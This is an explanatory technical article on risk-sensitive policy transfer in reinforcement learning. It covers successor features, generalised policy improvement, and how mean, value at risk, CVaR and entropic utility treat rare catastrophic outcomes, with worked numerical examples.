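# Risk-sensitive policy transfer in reinforcement learning: generalised policy improvement and rare catastrophic outcomes

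## How stored policies are reused on a new task

Risk-sensitive policy transfer is the reuse of learned behaviour on a new task, taking into account rare and very bad outcomes as well as the average result. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that steers a robot, say) learns how to act from numerical rewards. Learning from scratch is slow. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) write in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* that an agent typically needs several weeks' worth of uninterrupted play to learn a single Atari game, and they cite a study in which people sometimes reached the same level in fifteen minutes. An agent with a stock of useful behaviours could avoid learning from scratch whenever its goal changes. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) is a widely used way to reuse such behaviours, and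 in its original form it compares them by their average result alone.

### States, actions and returns

The usual model of the agent's problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. It also has dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state.

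One run of a policy produces a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on. The return is their discounted total:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts in full if it comes immediately and counts as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Since the dynamics may be random, the same policy can have a different return on each run. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the average return when the agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows π. Computing these values is called policy evaluation. Once the agent has Q^π, it can form a new policy by taking the action with the highest value in each state. A theorem of Richard Bellman's guarantees that this new policy is at least as good as π.

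### Pricing an old policy on a new task

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) defines a transfer problem in which only the reward changes, while the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor stay fixed. Transfer to an environment that behaves differently needs further tools. Each reward function is a task. For example, if a producer's production line is stable but the prices of its goods change, the new prices create a new task. The agent has a library of source policies from earlier tasks and faces a target task.

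It could evaluate every source policy on the target task from scratch, but it might as well spend that effort on learning the new task directly. Successor features remove most of the cost. The idea starts from a reward that is a weighted sum of features:

r = φᵀw

Here φ is a list of d numbers describing what happens in a transition, for instance whether the agent has just picked up an object of a certain class, and w is a list of d weights, one per feature. The features are the same for all tasks, and w alone distinguishes one task from another. Putting this reward into the definition of Q gives

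Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ᵀw + γφ₂ᵀw + γ²φ₃ᵀw + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]ᵀw = ψ^π(s, a)ᵀw

The weights can be moved outside the expectation because they are constant and expectation is linear. The remaining expectation, ψ^π(s, a), is the vector of successor features. It gives the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π, and it does not include the reward. The agent can learn it with ordinary value-learning methods, using each feature in place of the reward, and then store it with the policy.

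Evaluating an old policy's action on a new task now takes one dot product, d multiplications and a sum, with no further runs in the environment. The agent still needs w, which it can estimate by regressing the rewards it observes on the features. This method of evaluating stored policies is called generalised policy evaluation (GPE). Barreto and colleagues illustrate it with a commute. One route to the office has length 4, coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. For a commuter who has had breakfast, the weights on these features are −1.5, 1 and 0, so the route has a value of −3. When the commuter is hungry, the weight on food rises to 1 and the same three stored numbers give a value of 2.

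Any single reward function satisfies the linear form trivially, with the reward itself as a feature. It is harder to find one short list of features that serves all the tasks of interest. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) proposed using the rewards of a set of base tasks as the features. Each component of ψ is then the stored policy's ordinary action value on one base task, which made the method easier to combine with deep neural networks. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi, 2026) adopts a formulation by Reinke and Alameda-Pineda that does not require linearity. For each policy, the agent stores the discounted probability of meeting each possible feature value. On a new task, it multiplies each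 of these by the reward the task gives for that value and adds up the results.

### From one choice to a stitched policy

GPE gives the agent a value for every pairing of a source policy with an action. GPI takes the action that belongs to the highest of them:

π(s) = argmax over actions a of maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)ᵀw

where ψᵢ belongs to source policy i. A small invented example shows the rule at work in one state, with two source policies, two features and a choice between left and right.

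| Source policy and action | ψ | Value when w = (1, −1) | Value when w = (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1, left | (4, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Source 1, right | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Source 2, left | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Source 2, right | (0, 5) | −5 | 5 |

The agent uses the same stored numbers for two tasks. The first task rewards feature 1 and penalises feature 2, so the highest value is 4 and the agent goes left. The second puts weight 0.5 on feature 1 and 1 on feature 2, so the highest value is 5 and the agent goes right.

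The value of 4 is the average return for going left and then following source 1 to the end. Under GPI, however, the agent recalculates all the values in the next state, and if source 2 now has the highest one, the agent takes source 2's preferred action. Over a whole run, the agent can follow one source policy for a while, switch to another, and possibly return to the first. The resulting stitched policy may follow a path that no source policy would have followed.

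In the commuting example, the agent knows three routes, and its weights on distance, coffee and food are −1.5, 1 and 1. At home, the route through café A has the highest value, so the agent sets off that way. From café A, however, continuing to café B on another known route is worth more than going straight to the office. The agent switches routes and visits both cafés, which is the best route for those preferences and not one of the three it knew. Barreto and colleagues point out that the agent would not have found this route if no stored route had linked café A to café B. Their example also leaves out randomness. In a random environment, a policy can produce many different routes, and its value is an average over all of them.

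### What the theorems guarantee

Write Qᵢ for the value of source policy i on the target task and Q^π for the value of the GPI policy. If the Qᵢ are exact, then for every state and action

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

So the stitched policy is no worse than any source policy, whatever state it starts in. If no single source policy is best everywhere, the stitched policy is strictly better than each of them in at least one state. This is less obvious than it may look, because the maximum on the right takes its values from different policies in different states, so in general no actual policy achieves it.

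The proof by Barreto and colleagues starts from M(s, a), the largest of the source policies' values Qᵢ(s, a). Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, GPI chooses the action in the next state s′, and M is used to estimate the return from s′ onward. GPI chooses the action with the largest M, which is at least Qᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)), the value of following source policy i from s′. The immediate reward plus the discounted average of M over next states is therefore at least Qᵢ(s, a) for every i, and hence at least M(s, a). This means that one step of GPI never lowers the estimate. A second step cannot lower it either, and repeating the step indefinitely gives Q^π. The argument relies on averages having two properties. Raising the value of every next state raises the current value, and the value of a whole run can be calculated from the values of its later parts. Some other measures of a return do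 not combine across steps in this way.

In practice, policy evaluations contain errors. If every Qᵢ is accurate to within ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, the value used in the navigation experiments, this is 40ε, so an error of 0.1 weakens the guarantee by 4.

There is also a bound on how far the GPI policy can fall short of the best possible policy for the target task, with value Q*. It assumes that each source policy was optimal for its own task, with reward rⱼ:

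Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × (minⱼ ‖r − rⱼ‖ + ε)

The distance ‖r − rⱼ‖ is the largest difference between the two rewards over all states and actions. An agent that has solved a similar task should do well on this one, and the bound quantifies this. In 2018, Barreto and colleagues extended the bound to target rewards that the features cannot express. The extension adds a term for the distance from the true reward to the expressible reward that the agent uses in its place.

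The bound is loose when the tasks are far apart. Suppose, again for illustration, that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95. Every return then lies between −20 and 20, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 40. The bound already reaches 40 when the nearest source task's reward differs from the target's by 1 in a single place. For distant tasks, only the guarantee of doing no worse than the library is informative.

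Both results concern expected return only. GPI treats two policies with a Q of 5 as equal, even if one earns 5 on every run and the other usually earns a little more but occasionally loses heavily. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, warn that expected return can under-represent low-probability catastrophes. The theorem does not rule out a stitched policy that beats every source policy on average but has worse bad runs than any of them. Detecting the difference requires applying a risk measure to the distribution of returns.

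### Origins and early experiments

Successor features generalise the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 and which records how often a policy will visit each state. According to Barreto and colleagues, Mehta and colleagues were probably the first to combine the two operations. Their agent, however, chose one policy at the start and kept to it, so it did not combine parts of different policies. The present form dates from the 2016 paper, published in 2017.

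Its main test was a navigation problem in four rooms containing twelve objects of three classes. The agent had to collect good objects, avoid bad ones and reach a goal. The value of each class changed every 20,000 steps, creating a new task each time, for 250 tasks in total. The agent's average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies. That method in turn earned roughly twice the return of ordinary Q-learning, which started afresh on each task. In a second test, on a simulated robot arm, the agent trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8.

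The 2020 work used a simpler grid with two kinds of object, "coffee" and "food". Given one policy for collecting coffee and another for collecting food, GPI immediately produced reasonable behaviour on a task that required collecting coffee while avoiding food, although neither policy had learned to avoid anything. Q-learning trained on that task eventually did better. Such results are good evidence for fast transfer but provide little evidence about safety, because the scores are averages and the error bands in the four-room results show the standard error over 30 repetitions rather than the spread of returns between runs.

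### Current use

Much recent work replaces the finite library with one large model. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) describes models that train by interacting with an environment without rewards and must then produce a good policy for any later reward without further learning. In the version built on successor features, the network receives the state and a task vector, which plays the role of w. Fitting that vector to a new task is often a simple regression, and *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists how little computation this takes among the main advantages of this family of models. The regression requires examples of states with their rewards. When rewards can be obtained only by acting, as with direct human feedback, Bagot and colleagues have the model try out task vectors and learn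 from the resulting rewards. They have so far tested this on a 9 × 9 grid.

Such a model can still use GPI by taking the maximum over a set of candidate task vectors instead of a list of stored policies. Other designs improve on a single policy. *SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from one reference policy and, when there is room for only a few features, keeps those that best capture how the current action changes the future beyond what the current state already predicts. It then takes one improvement step for each new reward.

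Shrirao and colleagues also address the error term ε. They note that the usual way of training successor features with neural networks can oscillate or diverge, which would leave GPI choosing among unreliable values. They train on the full gradient of the prediction error, part of which the usual method ignores, and report the highest final return in all five domains they tried.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, trace the guarantee to two premises, fixed dynamics and a single decision maker, and prove that it can fail when several agents share an environment and each applies GPI to its own library. Each agent's stored values assume that its teammates still follow their old policies, so when they all recombine their policies, the team can do worse than every policy in the library. It is always safe for the whole team to switch together between policies it learned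 jointly, but then it cannot pursue different goals in different places. This limitation matters for traffic signals, one of their test problems, because a main road and a side street may need different things at the same hour.

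## What tail risk is and which measures register it

A policy's return distribution gives the probability of each return the policy can produce from a given state. Tail risk is the size and probability of the worst of those returns. A risk measure reduces the distribution to one number, which an agent can use to rank its policies. Every risk measure discards some information about the distribution, and the common measures differ in what they discard.

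The return distribution reflects only what the reward function scores. If a robot drives through an area it should have avoided and loses no reward for it, no measure of returns will register the error.

### Three routes compared

An invented example serves to compare the measures. The safe route always returns 10. The hazardous route returns 13 with probability 0.98 and −100 with probability 0.02. The mirror-image route returns 8.48 with probability 0.98 and 121.48 with probability 0.02. Higher numbers are better in every row of the table except variance. (Writers on finance, who developed several of these measures, usually reverse the sign and count losses.)

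| Measure | What it calculates | Safe | Hazardous | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average return | 10 | 10.74 | 10.74 |
| Variance | average squared distance from the mean | 0 | 250.27 | 250.27 |
| Value at risk, 5% | the return at the edge of the worst 5% | 10 | 13 | 8.48 |
| CVaR, 5% | average of the worst 5% of returns | 10 | −32.2 | 8.48 |
| Entropic utility, β = −0.1 | (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] | 10 | −60.9 | 8.68 |
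| Entropic utility, β = −0.005 | the same, with less caution | 10 | 9.985 | 10.21 |

An agent that maximises the mean takes the hazardous route. So does an agent that maximises value at risk, even though people use that measure to control risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) and entropic utility both favour the safe route.

### Mean and variance

The mean of the hazardous route is 0.98 × 13 + 0.02 × (−100) = 10.74, which is 0.74 more per run than the safe route. This advantage matters if the agent runs many times and its gains can offset its losses. It matters little if −100 stands for a wrecked robot, since the chance of at least one disaster in 50 runs is about 64%.

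Variance does register the disaster. The usual return of 13 lies 2.26 above the mean and the disaster lies 110.74 below it, so the variance is 0.98 × 2.26² + 0.02 × 110.74² = 250.27, of which the disaster contributes about 245. But squaring removes the sign of each deviation. Reflecting each return about the mean gives a mirror-image route, in which 13 becomes 8.48 and −100 becomes a rare windfall of 121.48. The two routes have the same mean and variance, so no rule that uses only these two numbers can distinguish them.

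Variance also doesn't measure how high or low returns are, so a route that always returns −100 has a variance of zero. In practice, people therefore subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Gimelfarb and colleagues, who interpret risk as return variance, get such a score by approximating entropic utility.

### Value at risk

Value at risk at level α is the α-quantile of the return distribution, the smallest number x such that the return is x or less with probability at least α. At a level of 5%, the hazardous route's value at risk is 13. The disaster has a probability of only 2%, so the worst 5% of runs also includes some that return 13, the highest return in that group. By this measure the hazardous route is the best of the three and the route with the windfall is the worst.

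Changing the disaster's return from −100 to −10,000 leaves value at risk at 13, because the measure depends on how often returns fall below a threshold, not how far below. With the original disaster of −100, lowering α to 1% changes value at risk from 13 to −100, because the disaster now makes up the whole tail. Choosing α therefore requires knowing roughly how rare disasters are.

At exactly 2%, the quantile is either −100 or 13, depending on the convention used to define it. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, point out that when the quantile is not unique, the natural estimate from a sample does not converge, however large the sample grows. On the hazardous route, the estimated 2% value at risk would keep switching between −100 and 13 as more runs were added.

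### CVaR

CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the hazardous route, the worst 5% consists of the 2% of runs that end in disaster and another 3% that return 13:

CVaR = (0.02 × (−100) + 0.03 × 13) / 0.05 = −32.2

The calculation has to split the probability of the return 13, taking 3 percentage points of it and leaving the other 95. A tempting shortcut is to average all returns at or below the value at risk. Here that threshold is 13, every return lies at or below it, and the shortcut gives 10.74, the ordinary mean. The disaster has vanished again. Acerbi and Tasche show that the shortcut is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when single values carry positive probability. Their definition, under the name expected shortfall, works for both:

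CVaR = (1/α) × (E[R; R ≤ q] + q × (α − P[R ≤ q]))

Here q is the value at risk, and E[R; R ≤ q] is the contribution to the mean from returns of q or less. With q = 13 the formula gives (10.74 − 12.35)/0.05 = −32.2. The point matters in practice because models based on scenarios and finite samples are common and produce such distributions, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) note in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

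The level α sets the degree of caution. At 2% or less, the hazardous route's CVaR is −100. Above that it is 13 − 2.26/α, which gives −9.6 at 10%, 1.7 at 20% and the mean of 10.74 at 100%. An agent prefers the hazardous route only if it averages over more than about the worst 75% of outcomes. Unlike value at risk, which can jump from one extreme to the other after a small change in α, CVaR changes continuously.

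There is a second way to write it:

CVaR = max over s of { s − E[max(s − R, 0)] / α }

The formula subtracts 1/α times the average shortfall of the return below a threshold s from s itself, then picks the s that gives the largest result. For the hazardous route the best s is 13 and the average shortfall is 0.02 × 113 = 2.26, which again gives 13 − 45.2 = −32.2. The best threshold is also the value at risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev used this connection in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* to calculate value at risk and optimise CVaR at the same time. For a fixed threshold, the expression contains only an ordinary expectation, which is far easier to optimise than a quantile.

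CVaR ignores everything outside the worst fraction α, so the mirror-image route would still score 8.48 if its windfall were a million. Within that fraction, CVaR depends only on the average return. Suppose a fourth route returns −32.2 with probability 0.05 and 13 otherwise. It has the same mean as the hazardous route, 10.74, and the same CVaR at 5%, although its worst return is −32.2 rather than −100. If −100 is unrecoverable and −32.2 is not, CVaR at this level does not reflect that difference. Entropic utility at β = −0.1 does separate the two routes, scoring the fourth −4.1 and the hazardous one −60.9.

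Rarity also limits what an agent can learn from experience. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average of the worst 5% of a sample converges to CVaR as the sample grows, but in 20 runs the worst 5% is a single run. There is about a two in three chance that 20 runs on the hazardous route include no disaster, in which case the estimated CVaR and entropic utility are both 13.

### Entropic utility

Entropic utility is U_β[R] = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]. When β is negative, the exponential turns low returns into very large numbers. The formula averages these numbers, then takes the logarithm and divides by β to convert the result back into units of return. If the return is certain, these steps cancel and the utility equals the return, so the safe route scores 10 for every β.

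At β = −0.1, the exponential term is exp(10) ≈ 22,026 for the disaster and exp(−1.3) ≈ 0.27 for the usual return. Multiplied by their probabilities, these become 440.5 and 0.27, so the disaster accounts for nearly the whole sum and the utility is −60.9. At β = −0.005, the two exponentials are 1.65 and 0.94. The disaster's share of the sum is now only a little larger than its probability, and the utility is 9.985, just below the safe route's 10.

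The utility approaches the mean return as β approaches zero, and the worst possible return, here −100, as β goes to minus infinity. The agent's choice changes at about β = −0.0049, which would not look obviously cautious or reckless to a designer, because β can only be interpreted relative to the size of the rewards. CVaR's α can be interpreted by itself because it is a fraction of outcomes.

The dependence on scale follows from an identity:

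U_β[cR] = c × U_{cβ}[R], for c > 0

Multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect on the ranking of policies as multiplying β by c. Suppose the rewards in the example are in dollars, and a programmer converts them to hundreds of dollars but leaves β at −0.1. The safe route now scores 0.100 and the hazardous route 0.106, so the agent takes the hazardous route even though no outcome has changed. Anyone who reuses a value of β on another task has to check that the two tasks' rewards are of comparable size.

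### The axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". For random returns X and Y, and a score U where higher is better, the properties are as follows.

- **Monotonicity:** if X is at least as large as Y in every outcome, then U[X] ≥ U[Y].
- **Cash invariance:** U[X + c] = U[X] + c for any constant c. A guaranteed extra 5 raises the score by exactly 5.
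- **Concavity:** U[λX + (1 − λ)Y] ≥ λU[X] + (1 − λ)U[Y] for λ between 0 and 1. Spreading a stake over two prospects scores at least as well as the weighted average of their separate scores.
- **Positive homogeneity:** U[λX] = λU[X] for λ ≥ 0. Doubling every return doubles the score.

Artzner and colleagues used superadditivity, U[X + Y] ≥ U[X] + U[Y], in place of this list's concavity axiom. The two conditions are equivalent for a positively homogeneous measure. The concavity axiom concerns mixing returns within a single run, as when half of a cargo goes by each of two roads, not tossing a coin to choose one road for the whole cargo.

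| Measure | Monotonicity | Cash invariance | Concavity | Positive homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean minus a multiple of variance | no | yes | yes | no |
| Value at risk | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic utility, β < 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The variance penalty breaks the most basic of these rules. A route that returns 10 with probability 0.98 and 60 with probability 0.02 is never worse than the safe route and sometimes much better. Its mean is 11 and its variance is 49, so with a penalty of 0.05 per unit of variance it scores 8.55, and the agent chooses the safe route instead.

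Value at risk is not concave, and Acerbi and Tasche give a simple example with two risky bonds that never default together. If each bond loses 100 with probability 3%, either bond held alone has a 5% value at risk of 0, because its probability of default is below 5%. An investor who puts half of the money into each bond loses 50 with probability 6%, so the value at risk falls to −50. By this measure the investor should not diversify. Diversification improves CVaR, however, from −60 for either bond alone to −50 for the mixed holding.

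Entropic utility lacks only positive homogeneity, and there is disagreement about whether that is a fault. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, argue that the risk of a position can grow faster than its size, for instance because a very large holding creates liquidity problems. They keep the other three properties and call this wider class convex measures of risk, which includes the entropic measure. If the stakes in the route example are multiplied by 20, the entropic utility of the hazardous route at β = −0.005 goes from 9.985, nearly tied with the safe route's 10, to about −1,218 against 200. CVaR at 5% goes from −32.2 against 10 to −644 against 200, so both values are multiplied by 20. The extra caution under entropic utility may be what the designer wants if the stakes really are 20 times higher, but it is an error if only the unit of measurement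 has changed.

The proof of the GPI theorem relied on monotonicity and on the value of a whole run following from the values of its later parts. A measure can be coherent when applied once to the whole return and still lack the second property.

### Risk measures as pessimism about probabilities

The axioms imply that, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, every coherent measure is a worst-case average, meaning the lowest mean return across a set of alternative probability distributions. Föllmer and Schied prove that convex measures have a similar form, except that each distribution carries a penalty, which one adds to its mean before taking the lowest.

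For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the original probabilities by at most 1/α. At 5% the limit is 20, so the probability of disaster on the hazardous route can rise from 0.02 to 0.4. The mean is then 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 13 = −32.2, which is the route's 5% CVaR. Entropic utility has no such limit. Instead, it penalises each alternative distribution by its relative entropy from the original (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), divided by the size of β. At β = −0.1 the penalty is small, and the worst case puts the probability of disaster at 0.9994. At β = −0.005 the penalty is large, and the probability rises only to 0.035. An agent using entropic utility at β = −0.1 therefore behaves almost as if the disaster were certain, which is not apparent from the value of β alone.

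Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, present risk aversion and robustness to wrong probabilities as two descriptions of the same object. They also use a coherent measure that is easier to learn from samples: the average, over many draws, of the worst of N independent outcomes. On the hazardous route, this average is 10.74 for N = 1, 8.53 for N = 2, 2.14 for N = 5 and −7.67 for N = 10, so N sets the degree of risk aversion, as α does in CVaR. The measure is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

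A learning agent can estimate the worst-of-N measure without bias from a single batch of N possible next states, because the measure is an ordinary expectation over batches. Most coherent measures depend nonlinearly on the transition probabilities, so the agent cannot estimate them without bias from one observed transition. Patel and Ruszczyński apply the worst-of-N measure at every step to the value of the next state, rather than once to the whole return. They use N = 2 to train a simulated underwater robot that risks destruction at each step while it collects and transmits information. Their method requires a simulator, or some other way to sample several next states from the same state and action.

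## Why averaging leads transfer onto the hazardous route

The original form of GPI compares average returns, so an agent can evaluate its source policies without error and still choose a route that ends in disaster in one run out of fifty. According to Gimelfarb and colleagues, this can happen even when every source policy is risk-averse.

### How a mean selects the hazard

In the invented example from the comparison of risk measures, the safe route always returns 10, while the hazardous route returns 13 in 98% of runs and −100 in the other 2%. An agent at the junction between the two routes has one source policy for each.

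The agent values each route by the dot product of its successor features, ψ, and the reward weights. Suppose the first feature is the ordinary payoff, with weight 1, and the second marks a disaster, with weight −100. The safe source policy has ψ = (10, 0). The hazardous one has ψ = (12.74, 0.02), because it earns a payoff of 13 in 98% of runs and ends in disaster in the other 2%. The values are 10 and 12.74 − 2 = 10.74, so an agent using GPI takes the hazardous route.

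The agent's calculation uses the disaster's exact probability and full loss, but averaging multiplies that loss by 2%. The resulting deduction of 2 is smaller than the extra 2.74 that the hazardous route earns in ordinary payoffs, so the agent chooses that route. More data or a better neural network would not change the choice, because there is no estimation error to correct.

The guarantee of Barreto and colleagues also holds, because it concerns expected return, and the new policy's expected return of 10.74 is no lower than that of either source policy. Later work also defines value as expected return. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends one of the original performance bounds to tasks with different dynamics, and "robust" refers to these changes in dynamics. The bound limits how much average return the agent can lose, but not how bad its worst runs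 can be.

Stitching can make the agent riskier than any source policy. Suppose a run passes through two such junctions and continues after a disaster, so the two returns add up. Source A takes the hazardous route at the first junction and the safe one at the second, and source B does the reverse. At the first junction, taking the hazardous route and then following source B has the highest value, 10.74 + 10.74 = 21.48. The hazardous route also has the higher value at the second junction, so the agent takes it twice.

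| Policy | Mean return | Chance of at least one disaster | CVaR, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 20.74 | 2% | −22.2 |
| Source B | 20.74 | 2% | −22.2 |
| GPI | 21.48 | 3.96% | −64.4 |

The stitched policy improves on both sources by 0.74 on average, as the theorem allows. It also nearly doubles the chance of a disaster, and the average of its worst 5% of runs is almost three times as bad.

### Why risk-averse source policies are not enough

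Gimelfarb and colleagues point out that risk-neutral evaluation on the target task can undo the effect of training the source policies to avoid risk. One reason is that GPI considers every available action, including those that a source policy would never take.

Suppose the library contains only the policy that takes the safe route. At a single junction, following that policy has a value of 10, while taking the hazardous route once and following the policy afterwards has a value of 10.74. GPI therefore takes the hazardous route, even though the only source policy never does. With a single source policy, GPI reduces to Bellman's ordinary policy improvement. An agent that measures improvement by average return will abandon any precaution that lowers the average.

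The other reason is that a policy is risk-averse only with respect to the rewards it learned from. A risk-averse agent has little reason to avoid a hazard that carries almost no penalty, so it may learn to go straight past it. If the same hazard carries a large penalty on a later task, the stored policy will be too risky there.

### The grid example

Gimelfarb and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a 5-by-5 grid, which the agent crosses from a start cell to a goal. The agent makes its intended move with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes one of the four possible moves at random. Because the random move is sometimes the intended one, the agent goes in a wrong direction 15% of the time. A move off the grid leaves the agent in place.

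Reaching the goal gives a reward of 20 and each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. Some cells contain traps of type X or type Y, which end the run and give a fixed penalty.

| Task | Cost of X | Cost of Y |
|---|---|---|
| First source task | 20 | 20 |
| Second source task | 0 | 0 |
| Target task | 20 | 0 |

Each of the two source policies maximises entropic utility at β = −0.1 on its own task. Gimelfarb and colleagues calculated them by value iteration, which updates every state's value repeatedly until the values stop changing, so the result is free of learning errors. The first policy takes a safe route, while the second, trained where traps carry no penalty, takes a hazardous one.

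Even a trap with no penalty harms the agent in the second task, because it ends the run before the agent can collect the 20 points at the goal. At β = −0.1, that harm was too small to justify the longer route. A simplified calculation, invented for illustration, shows how one level of risk aversion can produce both behaviours. Suppose a two-step detour avoids all danger from traps, and an agent that falls loses the 20 points at the goal plus the trap's penalty. The table gives the highest chance of a fall that the agent would accept to save those two steps.

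| Measure | Trap costs 0 | Trap costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 5% |
| Entropic utility, β = −0.1 | 3.5% | 0.41% |

If the chance of a fall is 2%, an agent that uses entropic utility takes the shortcut when traps carry no penalty and the detour when the penalty is 20. A risk-neutral agent takes the shortcut in both cases. The penalty doubles the loss from a fall, which halves the highest chance of a fall that a risk-neutral agent will accept. Under entropic utility, the penalty multiplies the weight of a fall in the exponential average by e², or about 7.4. In the real grid, a risk-neutral agent likewise prefers the hazardous path in all three tasks.

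Gimelfarb and colleagues then evaluated both source policies on the target task, once by entropic utility at β = −0.1 and once by mean return. They built a GPI policy from each set of values and plotted the returns from 5,000 test runs.

When policies are evaluated by entropic utility, GPI produces a relatively safe route that is also optimal for the target task at that β. On this task, a longer path is worth taking to avoid X but not to avoid Y. The first source policy learned to avoid both types and the second learned to avoid neither, so neither could have produced this route alone. GPI combines the first policy's avoidance of X with the second's more direct path where Y is the only danger.

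When GPI evaluates source policies by mean return, it misses the safer route because the hazardous one has the better average on the target task. The agent therefore follows the source policy that learned when traps carried no penalty. Both GPI policies use the same two source policies, grid and target rewards, so the difference must come from the evaluation. Gimelfarb and colleagues conjecture that the GPI policy's attitude to risk depends mainly on this step, and they prove that evaluating policies by entropic utility restores the improvement guarantee in that measure.

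The example is a single grid built to demonstrate the failure, so it proves that the failure can occur but not how often it does in practice. In their slides, Gimelfarb and colleagues conclude that only risk-aware GPI gives the "correct" target policy. That is true for a designer who wants the caution of β = −0.1, but one who cares only about the average would call the hazardous path correct.

### Was the penalty simply too small?

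A defender of averaging can reply that if the disaster on the hazardous route is worse than −100, the designer should have set a larger penalty. The two routes have equal means when 0.98 × 13 − 0.02 × L = 10, which gives a loss L of 137. With any larger loss, risk-neutral GPI takes the safe route without a risk measure. In the simplified trap calculation, with a 2% chance of a fall, a trap penalty above 80 would have the same effect.

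This objection also applies to some of the experimental evidence. In their robot-arm task, Gimelfarb and colleagues chose a failure penalty of 3 and a failure probability of 0.035 so that a risk-neutral agent would prefer to enter the danger zone. By their simplified calculation, a penalty of about 7 would have reversed that preference. With successor features, the designer can change the penalty by altering one entry in w, if failure is already a feature.

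A larger penalty can correct a particular choice, but it does not make the agent more sensitive to rare, severe losses in general. The mean multiplies each loss by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 10 and a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 each lower it by 1. Doubling every penalty increases both reductions to 2. With the original penalties, entropic utility at β = −0.005 falls by 1.02 for the first risk and 27.5 for the second, while CVaR at 5% falls by 10 for the first and 20 for the second.

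Risk analysts have long kept likelihood and consequence separate. *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats risk as a list of scenarios, each with its own likelihood and consequence. Paté-Cornell, in a 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes. Multiplying each likelihood by its consequence and summing the results loses the information needed to tell a frequent nuisance from a rare catastrophe.

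The penalty needed to keep the agent off the hazardous route also depends on the task. If the usual return on that route rises from 13 to 14, the loss must exceed 186 instead of 137. If the return stays at 13 but the chance of disaster falls to 1%, the loss must exceed 287. In transfer, the rewards change from task to task by design, so a penalty that worked on the source tasks may be too small on the next one. With the loss still at 100, the safe route has the higher CVaR at α = 5% in both cases, at 10 against −31.6 and −9.6 for the hazardous route. The designer still has to choose α, but can keep the same α when the rewards change.

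A penalty also requires the designer to know about the hazard in advance and decide how heavily to penalise it. *TRAM* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) studied transfer when a danger zone appears only after training. On a simulated robot arm, risk-neutral transfer had a failure rate of 85%, compared with 26% for the paper's method, which subtracts a separate risk penalty when it scores the source policies. The reward did not include the new danger, so no measure of returns could have reflected it, and averaging was therefore not the cause of those failures.

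### When the average is the right criterion

If the designer has valued every loss correctly and the agent will run many times, there is a good case for maximising the average. The extra 3 points from each successful run on the hazardous route can offset the occasional loss. Over 100 independent runs, the hazardous route has about a two in three chance of earning more in total than the safe route. That chance rises to about 92% over 1,000 runs and nearly 100% over 10,000. An operator who always chose the safe route would give up about 7,400 points over 10,000 runs to avoid losses that the business could absorb.

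The argument holds only if the −100 covers the full consequences of a disaster, including any later runs that a wrecked robot can no longer make, and if someone can bear the losses until the gains offset them. Gimelfarb and colleagues mention helicopter flight control, where one wrong decision could be catastrophic. An operator with a single helicopter may never make the later flights that would bring the average return close to its expected value.

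The runs must also be largely independent. Suppose 100 robots take the hazardous route on the same day and a storm either destroys them all or leaves them all unharmed. With the same 2% chance of disaster, the fleet returns 1,300 on 98% of days and −10,000 on the others. The average per robot is still 10.74, but the fleet faces the same gamble as a single robot, with the gains and losses multiplied by 100.

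## Generalised policy improvement with entropic utility

In the grid example, GPI found the safer route once the agent scored its source policies by entropic utility instead of mean return. Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that, in general, the stitched policy has at least the entropic utility of the best source policy, minus an allowance for evaluation errors. The proof works because entropic utility, like the mean, lets an agent calculate the value of a whole run from the values of its later parts.

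### Splitting a run into steps

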